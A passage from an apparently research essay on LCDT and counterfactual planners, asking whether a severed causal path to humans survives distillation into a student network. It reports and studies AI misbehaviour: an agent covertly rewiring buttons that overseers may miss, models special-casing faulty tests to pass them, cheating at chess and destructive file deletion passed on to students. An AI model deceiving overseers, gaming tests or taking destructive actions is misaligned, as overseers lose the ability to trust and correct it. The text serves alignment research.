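The door example also applies to training from human feedback. Suppose a person scores the agent's action 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. LCDT cuts the link from the action to the person's judgement, so every action scores the same. If software computes the same score directly from the action, no agent is on the path and LCDT chooses correctly.

Holtman concludes that in reinforcement learning, when a human supplies the reward, a random policy does as well as any other in the altered model. When a sensor supplies the reward, LCDT may work well, and the agent has less reason to manipulate bystanders. A MONA agent learns from an overseer's approval, so MONA depends on the path that LCDT removes.

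LCDT also cuts the links from the agent's current decision to its own later decisions, so its ability to plan depends on its prior over those decisions. Under a prior that it will do nothing from now on, the agent has no reason to take the first step of a long plan. If the prior is that it will probably carry on in the same way, it may start building a factory and expect its later decisions to finish the job, provided that the causal path to the factory avoids other agents. An LCDT agent can therefore pursue long-term plans, but the prior determines which ones, and nobody has a settled way to choose it.

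Hubinger and Shimi accept these losses and give the agent a different job, which is to output whatever some trusted process would output. Their usual example is HCH, an idealised person who can consult simulated copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies. The agent's score depends on how closely its action matches HCH's, and no other agent's decision comes between the action and the score. An ordinary CDT agent with this goal would have a reason to tamper with its own model of HCH to make it easier to predict, but an LCDT agent sees nothing to gain from that.

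In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* (2021), Hubinger argues that systems with goals of this kind could do powerful long-range work without any incentive to deceive, and presents LCDT as a proof of concept. The argument depends on HCH being safe, and Shimi is less convinced of that than Hubinger.

### Deciding which nodes are agents

All of LCDT's guarantees depend on the labels. If the model represents a person as a mass of interacting cells, with no node labelled as a decision, the agent finds no link to cut. Hubinger and Shimi agree that LCDT would then allow deception. One reader imagines an agent that is sure it can't influence people, but has found inputs to certain "biological neural nets" that make useful things happen. Shimi replies that the model should record when it splits an agent into parts, and still treat the whole as something the LCDT agent can't influence.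 If designers could arrange that, the LCDT agent wouldn't believe it could influence the neural nets either, but the reply doesn't explain how to produce labels that achieve this.

There are some grounds for hope. A model trained on human writing probably already has some concept of an agent, because so much of that writing is about what people want and do. Designers could also train the system to label agents as humans do. Humans tend to see agents where there are none, which is safer than missing real ones. Holtman adds that even imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

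However, applying the agent label broadly makes imitation harder. Joe Collman, who pressed the objections hardest in the discussion, points out that an accurate simulation of an agent behaves like an agent, so a label broad enough to protect people should also cover the simulation. The LCDT agent would then ignore some of the effects of adjusting its own simulation, and would adjust it badly. Hubinger called this "a real concern". He suggested that the agent might simulate people using processes that are not themselves agents, which could be safer, but conceded that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

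### The burnt kite

Collman's best-known case concerns a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. The agent's prior probability of burning the kite is, say, 10%. After the cut, its forecast of what the person will do must be the same for every action it considers, so it expects the person to keep flying a kite that the agent has just burnt. Collman says such an agent could be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the person is still flying it.

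The kite example generalizes because almost anything an agent does will slightly change what other people can do afterwards. Collman concludes that an LCDT agent must either believe its actions have no effects or plan with a model that contradicts itself.

Shimi argues that the agent meets no contradiction when it decides, because it uses only the truncated graph, which lacks the information that would expose the conflict. Hubinger accepts that the model is incoherent but thinks this does little harm, because the agent uses that model only to choose actions and learns from the accurate one. Holtman observes that a causal model always returns some score, even for a situation as odd as this one, in which the person mimes flying an invisible kite, perhaps holding a rope attached to nothing. The danger is that a strange model will give strange scores and so recommend strange actions. Holtman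 thinks his own planning worlds suffer less from this, because they mostly change the agent's software and leave the physical world as it was.

I think Collman's follow-up does more damage than the kite.

After the agent cuts a path, its choice can depend on how the designer drew the diagram, even between diagrams that represent the same facts. Suppose the agent could free some memory by deleting itself. If the diagram has an arrow straight from deletion to free memory, deletion looks attractive. If the arrow runs through the memory used by the agent's future self, and that self is labelled as an agent, the cut removes the benefit.

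Hubinger replies that an agent with this flaw would delete itself in training, where people would notice and correct it. Collman doubts that correction would get very far, because an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm for a tiny gain elsewhere, as long as the harm reaches it only through other agents. Hubinger again answers that the agent would be imitating HCH, which wouldn't delete itself to save memory.

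### The rewired buttons

An agent can also leave a decision alone and change what the decision does. Suppose a person is about to press button A or button B, and the agent swaps the wires. LCDT cuts the link from the agent to the person's choice but keeps the links from both the agent and the person to the buttons. The agent can therefore predict which button the person will press and wire it to do what the agent prefers. Carey and colleagues' warning about proxies applies here, because controlling the result of a choice can serve the agent as well as controlling the choice.

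Shimi first classed this as open misbehaviour. The agent believes that nothing it does will change the person's choice, so it has no reason to hide the wiring, and an overseer can catch it in training. But the agent has no reason to reveal the wiring either. If developers keep removing the cases they notice, only the cases they miss will survive. Shimi agreed this is a real problem and said that LCDT doesn't try to solve it.

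### What a copy would have to reproduce

Hubinger and Shimi use the utility nodes in their diagrams to represent what the agent is trying to maximise, and they say explicitly that these are not training rewards. *Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay that Hubinger co-wrote, makes the same distinction between the reward that a training environment gives and the utility that an agent pursues. In a planner, the programmer writes the utility into the code, so the argument about incentives applies for as long as the code runs, but nobody writes a utility into a network that copies the planner.

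The cut is also a very small part of the system. Hubinger says that an LCDT agent should know that it can influence people but not care. This lets it keep learning from an accurate model, but the model contains everything the agent would need to exploit the path. Searching the same model without the cutting step would give an ordinary CDT agent.

Hubinger argues that the cut will last because an LCDT agent would never choose to abandon LCDT. In the agent's altered model, changing its future decisions achieves nothing. This argument applies to changes the agent might make to itself, but not to distillation, which engineers carry out.

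A student network is trained on the planner's actions without the two models that produced them. In the early rounds of Iterated Imitation, an LCDT teacher produces correct matches, but so would a program that had only the rule "copy the human". In the last round the teacher is indifferent, so its answer depends on how its code breaks ties, and the student learns to reproduce that too.

Holtman considers something close to distillation. In theory, one could obtain a counterfactual planner by training a reinforcement learner on the reward

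$$R^{\pi}(o, s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(o, s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which pays the learner for doing what the planner would do. Holtman warns that training might take impractically long. The formula mentions neither the planning world nor the missing arrow. Holtman remarks that a reward of this form can make any behaviour whatever look rational. And if we draw the learning world with this reward in it, the agent's indifference to the stop button generally won't show up as a missing path.

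Shimi draws a similar distinction when a reader asks why LCDT should make an agent easier to understand. A literal LCDT agent has a causal model in which people can find the part that represents the human. Shimi is not so sure about systems that "act like an LCDT agent but are not literally programmed to do so". The reader replies that even a literal agent might be a thin wrapper around one opaque function that predicts the human's answer. The two agree that people can probably learn more from a causal model than from a neural network, though neither has a firm argument.

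Training may not find an agent of the right kind. *How complex are myopic imitators* (2022) examines whether such imitators are simpler than deceptive rivals, since deep learning tends to favour simple functions. The comparison assumes a clean division between a world model and the algorithm that uses it. LCDT needs the same division so that it has a model in which to cut the path, but a network trained only to match actions may not be divided this way.

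## What a student learns from the planner's actions

The most direct way to distill a cut planner is behaviour cloning. Engineers run the planner, record every situation *s* it meets along with the action $a^*(s)$ it picks, and train a network to predict the action from the situation. For one recorded situation, Ruoss and colleagues write the loss, the number that training tries to make small, as

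$$-\log P_\theta\big(a^*(s)\mid s\big).$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the planner's choice. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. A cruder loss counts how often the network and the planner disagree. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this kind of loss to choose, from a set of candidate policies, the one that differs from the expert in the fewest recorded situations.

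Neither formula contains a reward, so cloning never rewards the student for moving someone out of the way, whereas training on the uncut return does. But the formulas also omit the planner's reasons, which the student has to infer.

### How far good copying gets us

A student that copies the planner closely enough has nearly the same effect on the protected variable, whatever rule it has learned, as long as conditions stay the same as in training.

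Suppose the planner is deterministic, and that in the situations the planner gets into, the student picks a different action with probability ε at each step. Let both set off from the same start and meet the same chance events. They do exactly the same things until the student first disagrees. Until then the student is still in situations the planner would have met, so ε still applies. The chance that their runs part somewhere in *T* steps is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step:

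$$\Pr(\text{the runs part within } T \text{ steps}) \le \varepsilon T.$$

If ε is 0.001 and a run lasts 100 steps, the student's run diverges from the planner's at most 10% of the time. The probability of anything happening to the protected variable in those 100 steps therefore differs between the student and the planner by at most 10 percentage points. If 2% of the planner's runs end with somebody in the river because they slipped, at most 12% of the student's runs do.

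Lost reward can add up faster than this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) argues informally that a student who gets completely lost after its first error forfeits everything it could have earned in the remaining steps, so the loss can grow as $\varepsilon T^2$. It credits the rigorous version to Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work. With the same numbers and at most one point per step, the loss is up to 10 points out of 100. Ross and Bagnell also showed that behaviour cloning has no better guarantee of this general form, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that a small mistake takes the student somewhere the expert never went, where it makes a larger mistake and moves further into unfamiliar situations.

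The same thing can happen to the person by the river. Once the runs diverge, the bound does not limit what the student does.

The bound is also an average over situations, so the errors could all occur in the worst ones. If one situation in a thousand offers a tempting push and the student takes it every time, ε is still only 0.001. If a service handles ten million such runs, up to a million could contain an error. For runs longer than 1/ε steps, here 1,000, the bound gives no guarantee. It also holds only if the student starts from the same mix of situations as the planner and acts in a world that responds in the same way.

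Real students can disagree with their teachers far more often than once in a thousand decisions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a network of about 270 million parameters trained to imitate Stockfish's best moves. On new positions of a familiar kind, the network matched the engine's first choice 56.3% of the time. That makes ε about 0.44, and the bound is useless by the third move. Much of this disagreement is harmless, because a chess position often has several good moves, and the network's choice was among Stockfish's top three 79.5% of the time. A designer with a protected variable would want to know which disagreements affect it. Even a harmless disagreement takes the student off the planner's route, where the bound no longer applies.

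### Three rules that fit the same record

If every episode of the barging task begins with a person on the path, and a small penalty for delay breaks the tie between pushing first and the cut planner's chosen action, the planner's record contains only one situation and one action. The substitute rules that fit this record lead to different actions than the cut does only in other situations.

| Rule | Person on the path | Person already in the river | Person on the path, bell within reach |
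|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the long way | long way | long way | long way |
| Maximise the return but never push | long way | short way | ring the bell, then short way |
| Plan with the path cut | long way | short way | long way |

Collecting more copies of the same episode gives a better estimate of ε, but doesn't tell us which rule the student follows.

A single episode that starts with the person already in the river rules out the policy "always take the long way". A deterministic cut planner never produces such an episode from the usual start, because it doesn't push. The engineers have to start an episode with the person in the river or let the planner occasionally act at random. If they use random actions, they should record what the planner would have chosen at each step rather than the random action it took. Otherwise the student also learns to push occasionally.

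"Never push" and "plan with the path cut" still lead to the same actions, whether the person is on the path or in the river. They differ only if the agent has another way to move the person, such as the bell that startles people into the water. An agent that maximises the return but never pushes will ring the bell, take the short way and collect 10, while the cut planner will go the long way and collect 1, provided its programmers have also cut the bell's arrow.

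The engineers could add bells to the training episodes. The student might then learn "never push and never ring", which fits the new record but fails with the next device, perhaps a thrown ball or a shouted warning. Each added device rules out one list of prohibitions, but longer lists still fit the record. The hope is that after enough devices the cut becomes simpler to represent than the list, and that training finds the simpler rule. The number of devices needed must be found by experiment and probably depends on the network.

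A record of the planner's scores would reveal more than a record of its choices. The cut planner scores a push at 1 at most, because in its model the best action afterwards is still to go the long way. A planner that counted the push's effect would score it at 10. A student trained on scores therefore has evidence that the planner gives no credit for clearing the path, not just that it doesn't push. But the recorded scores cover pushes and not bells, so the student could still learn "a push is worth the same as the long way" as an isolated fact.

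Ruoss and colleagues trained small chess networks, each with 9 million parameters, on either Stockfish's scores for every legal move or only its best moves. The network trained on scores solved 83.3% of puzzles, and the one trained on best moves solved 65.7%. Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position has about thirty legal moves to score but only one recorded choice.

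### Copying the wrong cause

A student can also attribute the planner's choice to the wrong feature of the situation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the network waits for the light before it brakes, so the light never comes on. With the dashboard masked out, the same network learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

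To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in standard control problems and Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. They trained comparison networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but without the previous action. Both kinds of network had almost zero error on held-out expert data. When the networks acted for themselves, those without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

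Wang and colleagues tested driving networks in a realistic video game. A network with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

These results undermine the obvious way to check a distilled policy, which is to test how well it predicts planner choices it didn't see in training. Held-out data from the planner's own runs contains the same misleading clues as the training data.

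The clue in most of these tests was arguably artificial. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues worked with simplified environments, and it studies a version of the problem that arises naturally. When a network can see recent history, it can often infer the expert's last action and repeat it. If the long way round the river took fifty steps, repeating the last action would be right on forty-nine of them, and a student that had learned to do this would have learned almost nothing about which way to go at the fork, where the decision matters.

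Researchers still disagree about whether to call the problem causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes earlier work that rejected that diagnosis and blamed a feedback loop, in which the student's own actions change the situations it meets. According to the paper, the problem is unsolved under either name. Its examples include robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and according to the paper, nobody has shown that a fix for one such case works for another. Querying the expert as the student acts is a general remedy, but it takes a lot of resources. In the robot controller that the paper studies, one part of the network can match part of its target exactly by copying an input. More data would not remove this shortcut, because it is a perfect solution to the imitation problem.

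De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each input factor as either a cause of the expert's action or a distraction, which gives $2^n$ possibilities for *n* factors. They train a single network with random subsets of the input hidden, so that it can act under any of these possibilities. They can then find the right one by asking the expert about situations where versions of the policy disagree, or by running the versions and comparing their total reward. In two control tasks, the second method identified the true causes within tens of episodes.

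Comparing versions of a cut planner's student on total reward could backfire, because total reward includes gains made through the severed path and would favour any version that happened to push people. The designer would have to score the trial runs with the path-specific objective instead.

Eliminating causal confusion also wouldn't show whether the student has learned the cut. Causal confusion is a mistake about the arrows leading into the planner's choice, while the cut removes an arrow leading out of it. A student could correctly respond to the person's position and still follow the rule "never push".

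### What the student must be able to see

Causal theory gives exact conditions under which copying an expert's choices will reproduce the expert's results. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a drone that films cars on a highway. The drone records each car's speed and position but can't see the tail light of the car in front, which the human drivers also use. In a numerical version where every variable is 0 or 1, the drivers use what they see to earn a reward of 1 every time. A clone that exactly matches how often the drivers accelerate at each speed and position earns 0.5 on average, because it accelerates at the wrong moments.

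An outcome is "imitable" if the learner can compute, from the recorded data alone, a policy that gives the outcome the same probabilities as the expert's behaviour did. This has to hold in every causal model that has the same diagram. Zhang and colleagues prove two results:

- If the learner sees everything that directly influences the expert's action, and no hidden factor affects both that action and other variables, then cloning works.
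- More generally, take the diagram and remove the arrows that lead out of the action. The outcome is imitable exactly when some set of the learner's inputs blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. The learner then copies the expert's action probabilities given those inputs.

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, show that a single check on the causal diagram determines whether cloning can work, because if any set of inputs works, one particular set does. Their example is a driver who obeys a speed limit that the recordings leave out. A clone would average over the limits and drive too fast on winding roads and too slowly on highways. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, so cloning works in that context. Taking such contexts into account makes the general problem NP-hard,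 which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

These theorems are encouraging for distillation because engineers can log every input a planner reads, whereas a human driver may respond to things nobody recorded. If the student gets the same inputs as the planner, the first result applies. The definition allows any variable as the outcome, so we can choose the protected one. With enough data, cloning a cut planner then reproduces the planner's whole pattern of effects on the person's position.

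A student often gets less information than its teacher. A planner in a simulator may read the person's exact coordinates while the student gets a camera image. In fog the image doesn't show whether the path is clear, so the student takes the short way as often as the planner did in scenes that looked alike. In the barging task this only wastes a step, but it would matter in a task where the wrong choice hurts someone. Ruoss and colleagues found a mild case of this in chess. A game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. In play, Stockfish has access to the earlier moves, but their network gets little more than the current board, so they had to add a separate check for repetitions.

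The theorems also assume that teacher and student act under the same causal diagram. Installing the bell adds an arrow to that diagram, so a proof that the person's position was imitable before then no longer applies.

### Search or habit inside the network

Which rule a student learns depends partly on what a network can learn to compute. A network that could only store local habits could not learn "plan with the path cut" or "maximise the return but never push", since both need some form of look-ahead.

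The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of its move-choosing network trained on the results of an earlier model's tree searches, so it is a distilled planner. They switched off the external search and looked at positions that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. They asked whether the network already represents the third move of the winning line while it is choosing the first (counting each side's turn as one move).

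"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" gives three kinds of evidence that a chess network looks ahead. The first experiment replaced the network's internal activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. Second, a component of the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Third, a simple classifier that read the network's internal activity predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, against 15% for a network with random weights.

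Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in unusually sharp positions, and they didn't work out the full algorithm. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. Cruz also found signs that the network compares alternative lines. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one winning line often made the network switch to another. The amount of look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

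Networks can learn to plan without a planner to copy. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They could read from its internal activity which way it was going to push each box, watch it drop a route that wouldn't work, and change what it did by editing the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the machinery in a similar network and found connections that encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned causal model. Planning also appears in language models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) replicates in open models a planning circuit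 found earlier in a proprietary one, and cites Hanna and Ameisen, who argue that such planning emerges with scale.

So a student could in principle contain a model that lacks one causal link. But Stockfish and Leela's search both used the complete rules of chess, and the Sokoban networks learned from an ordinary reward. These studies show that networks can absorb search, but nothing in their training favored leaving out one of an action's effects.

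Other results suggest that a learned copy of a search is less reliable than the search itself. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on Stockfish's score for each move, without the plan behind the score. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, they record a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate takes. The network therefore can't tell a quick win from a slow one, and it sometimes switches between several winning plans and ends up with a draw or even a loss.

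Mészáros and colleagues tested their clone on chess variants it had not been trained on. In ordinary chess, it came third in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, and last in Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king. But it did about as well at Chess960 as at ordinary chess against opponents on a public chess site, many of whom presumably also rely on remembered openings.

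The network was much better at following the rules than at playing well. It made legal moves at least 96% of the time in most of the unfamiliar positions. On boards crowded with up to fifteen knights, it still moved legally 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. It had seen only legal moves and was never told which moves were illegal. "Never push" is a similar rule, which a student would learn from a record with no pushes. If the comparison holds, a prohibition could carry over to unfamiliar situations more reliably than the calculation that made pushing pointless.

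A network can calculate the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. The network's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the later layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from one of these safety preferences, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

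The search that produces Leela's training targets, run on the same puzzles, put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average, so the teacher would have got these positions right. The student's own calculation also reached the correct move, but its output followed a tendency that had worked well in ordinary games.

A student of a cut planner could go wrong in the same way. It might calculate, with the causal path removed, that the long way is best, but then push out of a habit that usually earns reward. Another student might calculate that clearing the path would earn 10, and go the long way only because it has a habit of not pushing. Both students could make no mistakes in training.

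The kind of student matters more when the network is better at looking ahead. A student that has learned that pushing would increase reward may also infer what the bell does, and a habit of not pushing won't stop it from ringing the bell.

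## What passes to a student besides the teacher's choices

So far, the student has learned only from the planner's choices or scores. In practice, if the teacher is a language model asked to plan, engineers may also train the student on the teacher's written reasoning, and may start it from the same pretrained weights as the teacher. The student may still miss some of the teacher's abilities, because it can't copy an ability that never shows in the teacher's outputs.

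### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Training a network only on good behaviour can still make it behave worse. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), an essay by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, demonstrates this with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model programming problems and some tests for its code, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model can pass every test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

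The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions for each problem and kept only the honest ones, which they checked with a second language model and by hand. This left 146 solutions, each with its reasoning. They removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions.

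On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often after training than before. When the instruction stayed in the prompts during training, hacking went down.

The reasoning in the solutions is probably the cause. Half of the solutions mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one solution, the model notices that a test expects the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20, considers a workaround, and then writes a correct function. Because the instruction had been removed, training on these solutions taught the model to think about passing bad tests without being asked. The reasoning apparently had more effect than the solutions' honest endings.

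The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. These results come from one small coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal agrees with readers that the experiment needs a comparison with students trained on the answers alone, and one reader expects most of the extra hacking to disappear in that case.

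It is less surprising that a model learns reward hacking when its training data contains hacks. Wang (2026) found that this can happen in supervised fine-tuning even when only a small fraction of the examples contain them. Azarbal and colleagues, by contrast, had removed all the hacks they could find.

A teacher that respects a cut can still produce training data that includes reasoning about the severed path. Suppose engineers tell a language model to plan the barging task while disregarding the effect of a push. It may write that pushing the person would open the short way and earn 10, that it must ignore this, and that the long way is therefore best. Every recorded action respects the cut, but a student trained on this text learns to calculate the value of the uncut path and then dismiss it. If the student encounters an unfamiliar device and makes the same kind of calculation without dismissing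 the result, it has a reason to use the device.

With a programmed planner, the designer can choose which reasoning to record. A trace of its search through the altered model shows the person staying put. But an LCDT planner also keeps an accurate model, and a log of that model's predictions would include the full uncut path. Recording only the search avoids this, although it trains the student to write something false about the world, and pretraining may have already taught the student otherwise.

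Azarbal's later work reverses the method by generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training the model to give those answers under prompts that tolerate it. A designer could do the same with a cut by stating it in full when the teacher plans and leaving it out when the student trains. The student would then learn to respect the cut without a reminder. The teacher's answers might still describe the forbidden path while rejecting it, so the designer would have to check whether the student had learned the description or the rejection.

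### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing suspicious reasoning may not be enough if the teacher and student start from the same weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts their main experiment, in which a language model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on the numbers comes to prefer owls too. Li, Ying and colleagues repeated this with cats in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). Their student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, up from 3.1% before training. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference did so in 2.9%.

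The explanation is easiest to see in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Li and colleagues trained a teacher on the digit outputs alone. They then gave a student the teacher's original starting weights and trained it only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student read digits with 75.16% accuracy. A student with different starting weights scored 9.52%, about the same as guessing.

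In the simplest version of the argument, the teacher and student each take one small step from the same weights $\theta_0$. Let $L$ be the loss that the teacher trains on and $g$ its gradient at $\theta_0$. The teacher moves to

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta_T\, g,$$

where $\eta_T$ is a small step size. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the extra outputs on the noise change with each weight. The student moves to reduce the squared difference between its extra outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$, this takes it to

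$$\theta_S \approx \theta_0 + \eta\, J^\top J\,(\theta_T - \theta_0) = \theta_0 - \eta\,\eta_T\, J^\top J\, g.$$

The effect on the teacher's loss is then

$$L(\theta_S) - L(\theta_0) \approx g^\top(\theta_S - \theta_0) = -\eta\,\eta_T\,\lVert J g\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student's step can't raise the teacher's loss. The step lowers the loss, even though the student sees nothing from the teacher's task, unless the teacher's learning had no effect on the outputs that the student copies.

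The argument works only if the two networks start from the same or nearly the same weights, because it uses the same $g$ and $J$ for both. If the student's starting weights are not close to the teacher's, most of the difference between their outputs comes from where they started, and the final expression is no longer a square.

The argument also covers only one small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run, using digit readers with three extra outputs. Across 100 runs, the students averaged 55.28% accuracy at reading digits. The direction that improved copying was almost perpendicular to the one that improved digit reading, but the two were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. With the shared part removed from each step, the students copied the extra outputs as well as before, but their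 digit-reading accuracy fell to 10.14%.

Here $L$ stands for whatever training changed the teacher after the shared initialization. Copying a teacher network, even on unrelated data, moves the student slightly towards what that training produced, whether that is a real cut in the causal path or a tendency to influence people. The argument doesn't apply to a planner made only of search code, because it has no weights to share with the student.

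### Whether a cut is the kind of trait that passes

Blank and colleagues find that in language models the trait mostly passes as a steering vector, a single direction added to the model's internal activity. A prompt about loving an animal caused a shift in the teacher's internal activity, and training produced a similar shift in the student. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. For four of the animals they tried, adding the vector never made the model prefer the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

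A general tendency to push might pass to the student separately from the teacher's choices, but a severed causal path is less likely to, because the right action depends on where the person is.

Students can learn rules that depend on the situation, but they follow them less reliably than their teachers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teachers' number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. For male names, both rates were 0.0%. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. A student that saw only the text needed 50 times as much data, and its rate peaked at 17.0%.

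The same researchers steered a model to cheat at a chess game it could win only by hacking, then trained students on numbers it generated. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Partial transfer therefore matters more for bad habits than for cuts, because a student that cheats half the time can do a lot of harm, while respecting a cut a quarter of the time protects nobody.

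Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) come closest to the case of a copied planner in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could either destroy something or take a milder action.

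| Agent | Destructive action first | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. Results varied widely between training runs. The 35.5% is the mean of three runs, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

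Students from a different model family also became more destructive on average, at 25.5% against 16.2%, although one of the three runs showed the opposite. The gradient argument doesn't predict this. The filter may partly explain it, because it discarded 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. Which tasks remain can carry information even if every remaining plan is harmless. In the barging task, engineers who delete every record that mentions pushing might remove most of the episodes with a person on the path, which are the ones that demonstrate the cut.

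Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this rule at all, but the teacher had learned it poorly.

Transfer may depend as much on the training method as on the trait. Most of these language-model experiments used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer first grew and then shrank as they enlarged the add-on, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw transfer only with this kind of restricted training. Transfer also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that prompt, but in only 13.0% under an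 empty one.

The effect can also occur when a student learns from rewards. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge with a hidden favourite animal score lists of numbers or invented syllables written by a student. The student never saw anything the judge wrote, but the student's preferences moved towards the judge's in 17 of 48 experimental settings. The shifts were small, about a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animal names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student, which is a reason to choose a judge from another family when a model supplies the approval for myopic training.

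Some defences exist for text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the signal, though an action such as turning left is hard to paraphrase. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for finding and blocking a hidden trait without knowing what it is. The method assumes that the trait shows consistently across tasks, which may not be true of a habit that appears only when someone blocks the path.

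### What a fresh student leaves behind

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the most hopeful evidence that a cut can survive distillation. Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The usual methods suppress the ability without destroying it, and a few steps of further training bring it back.

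Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly, so a test of their outputs would not have distinguished them.

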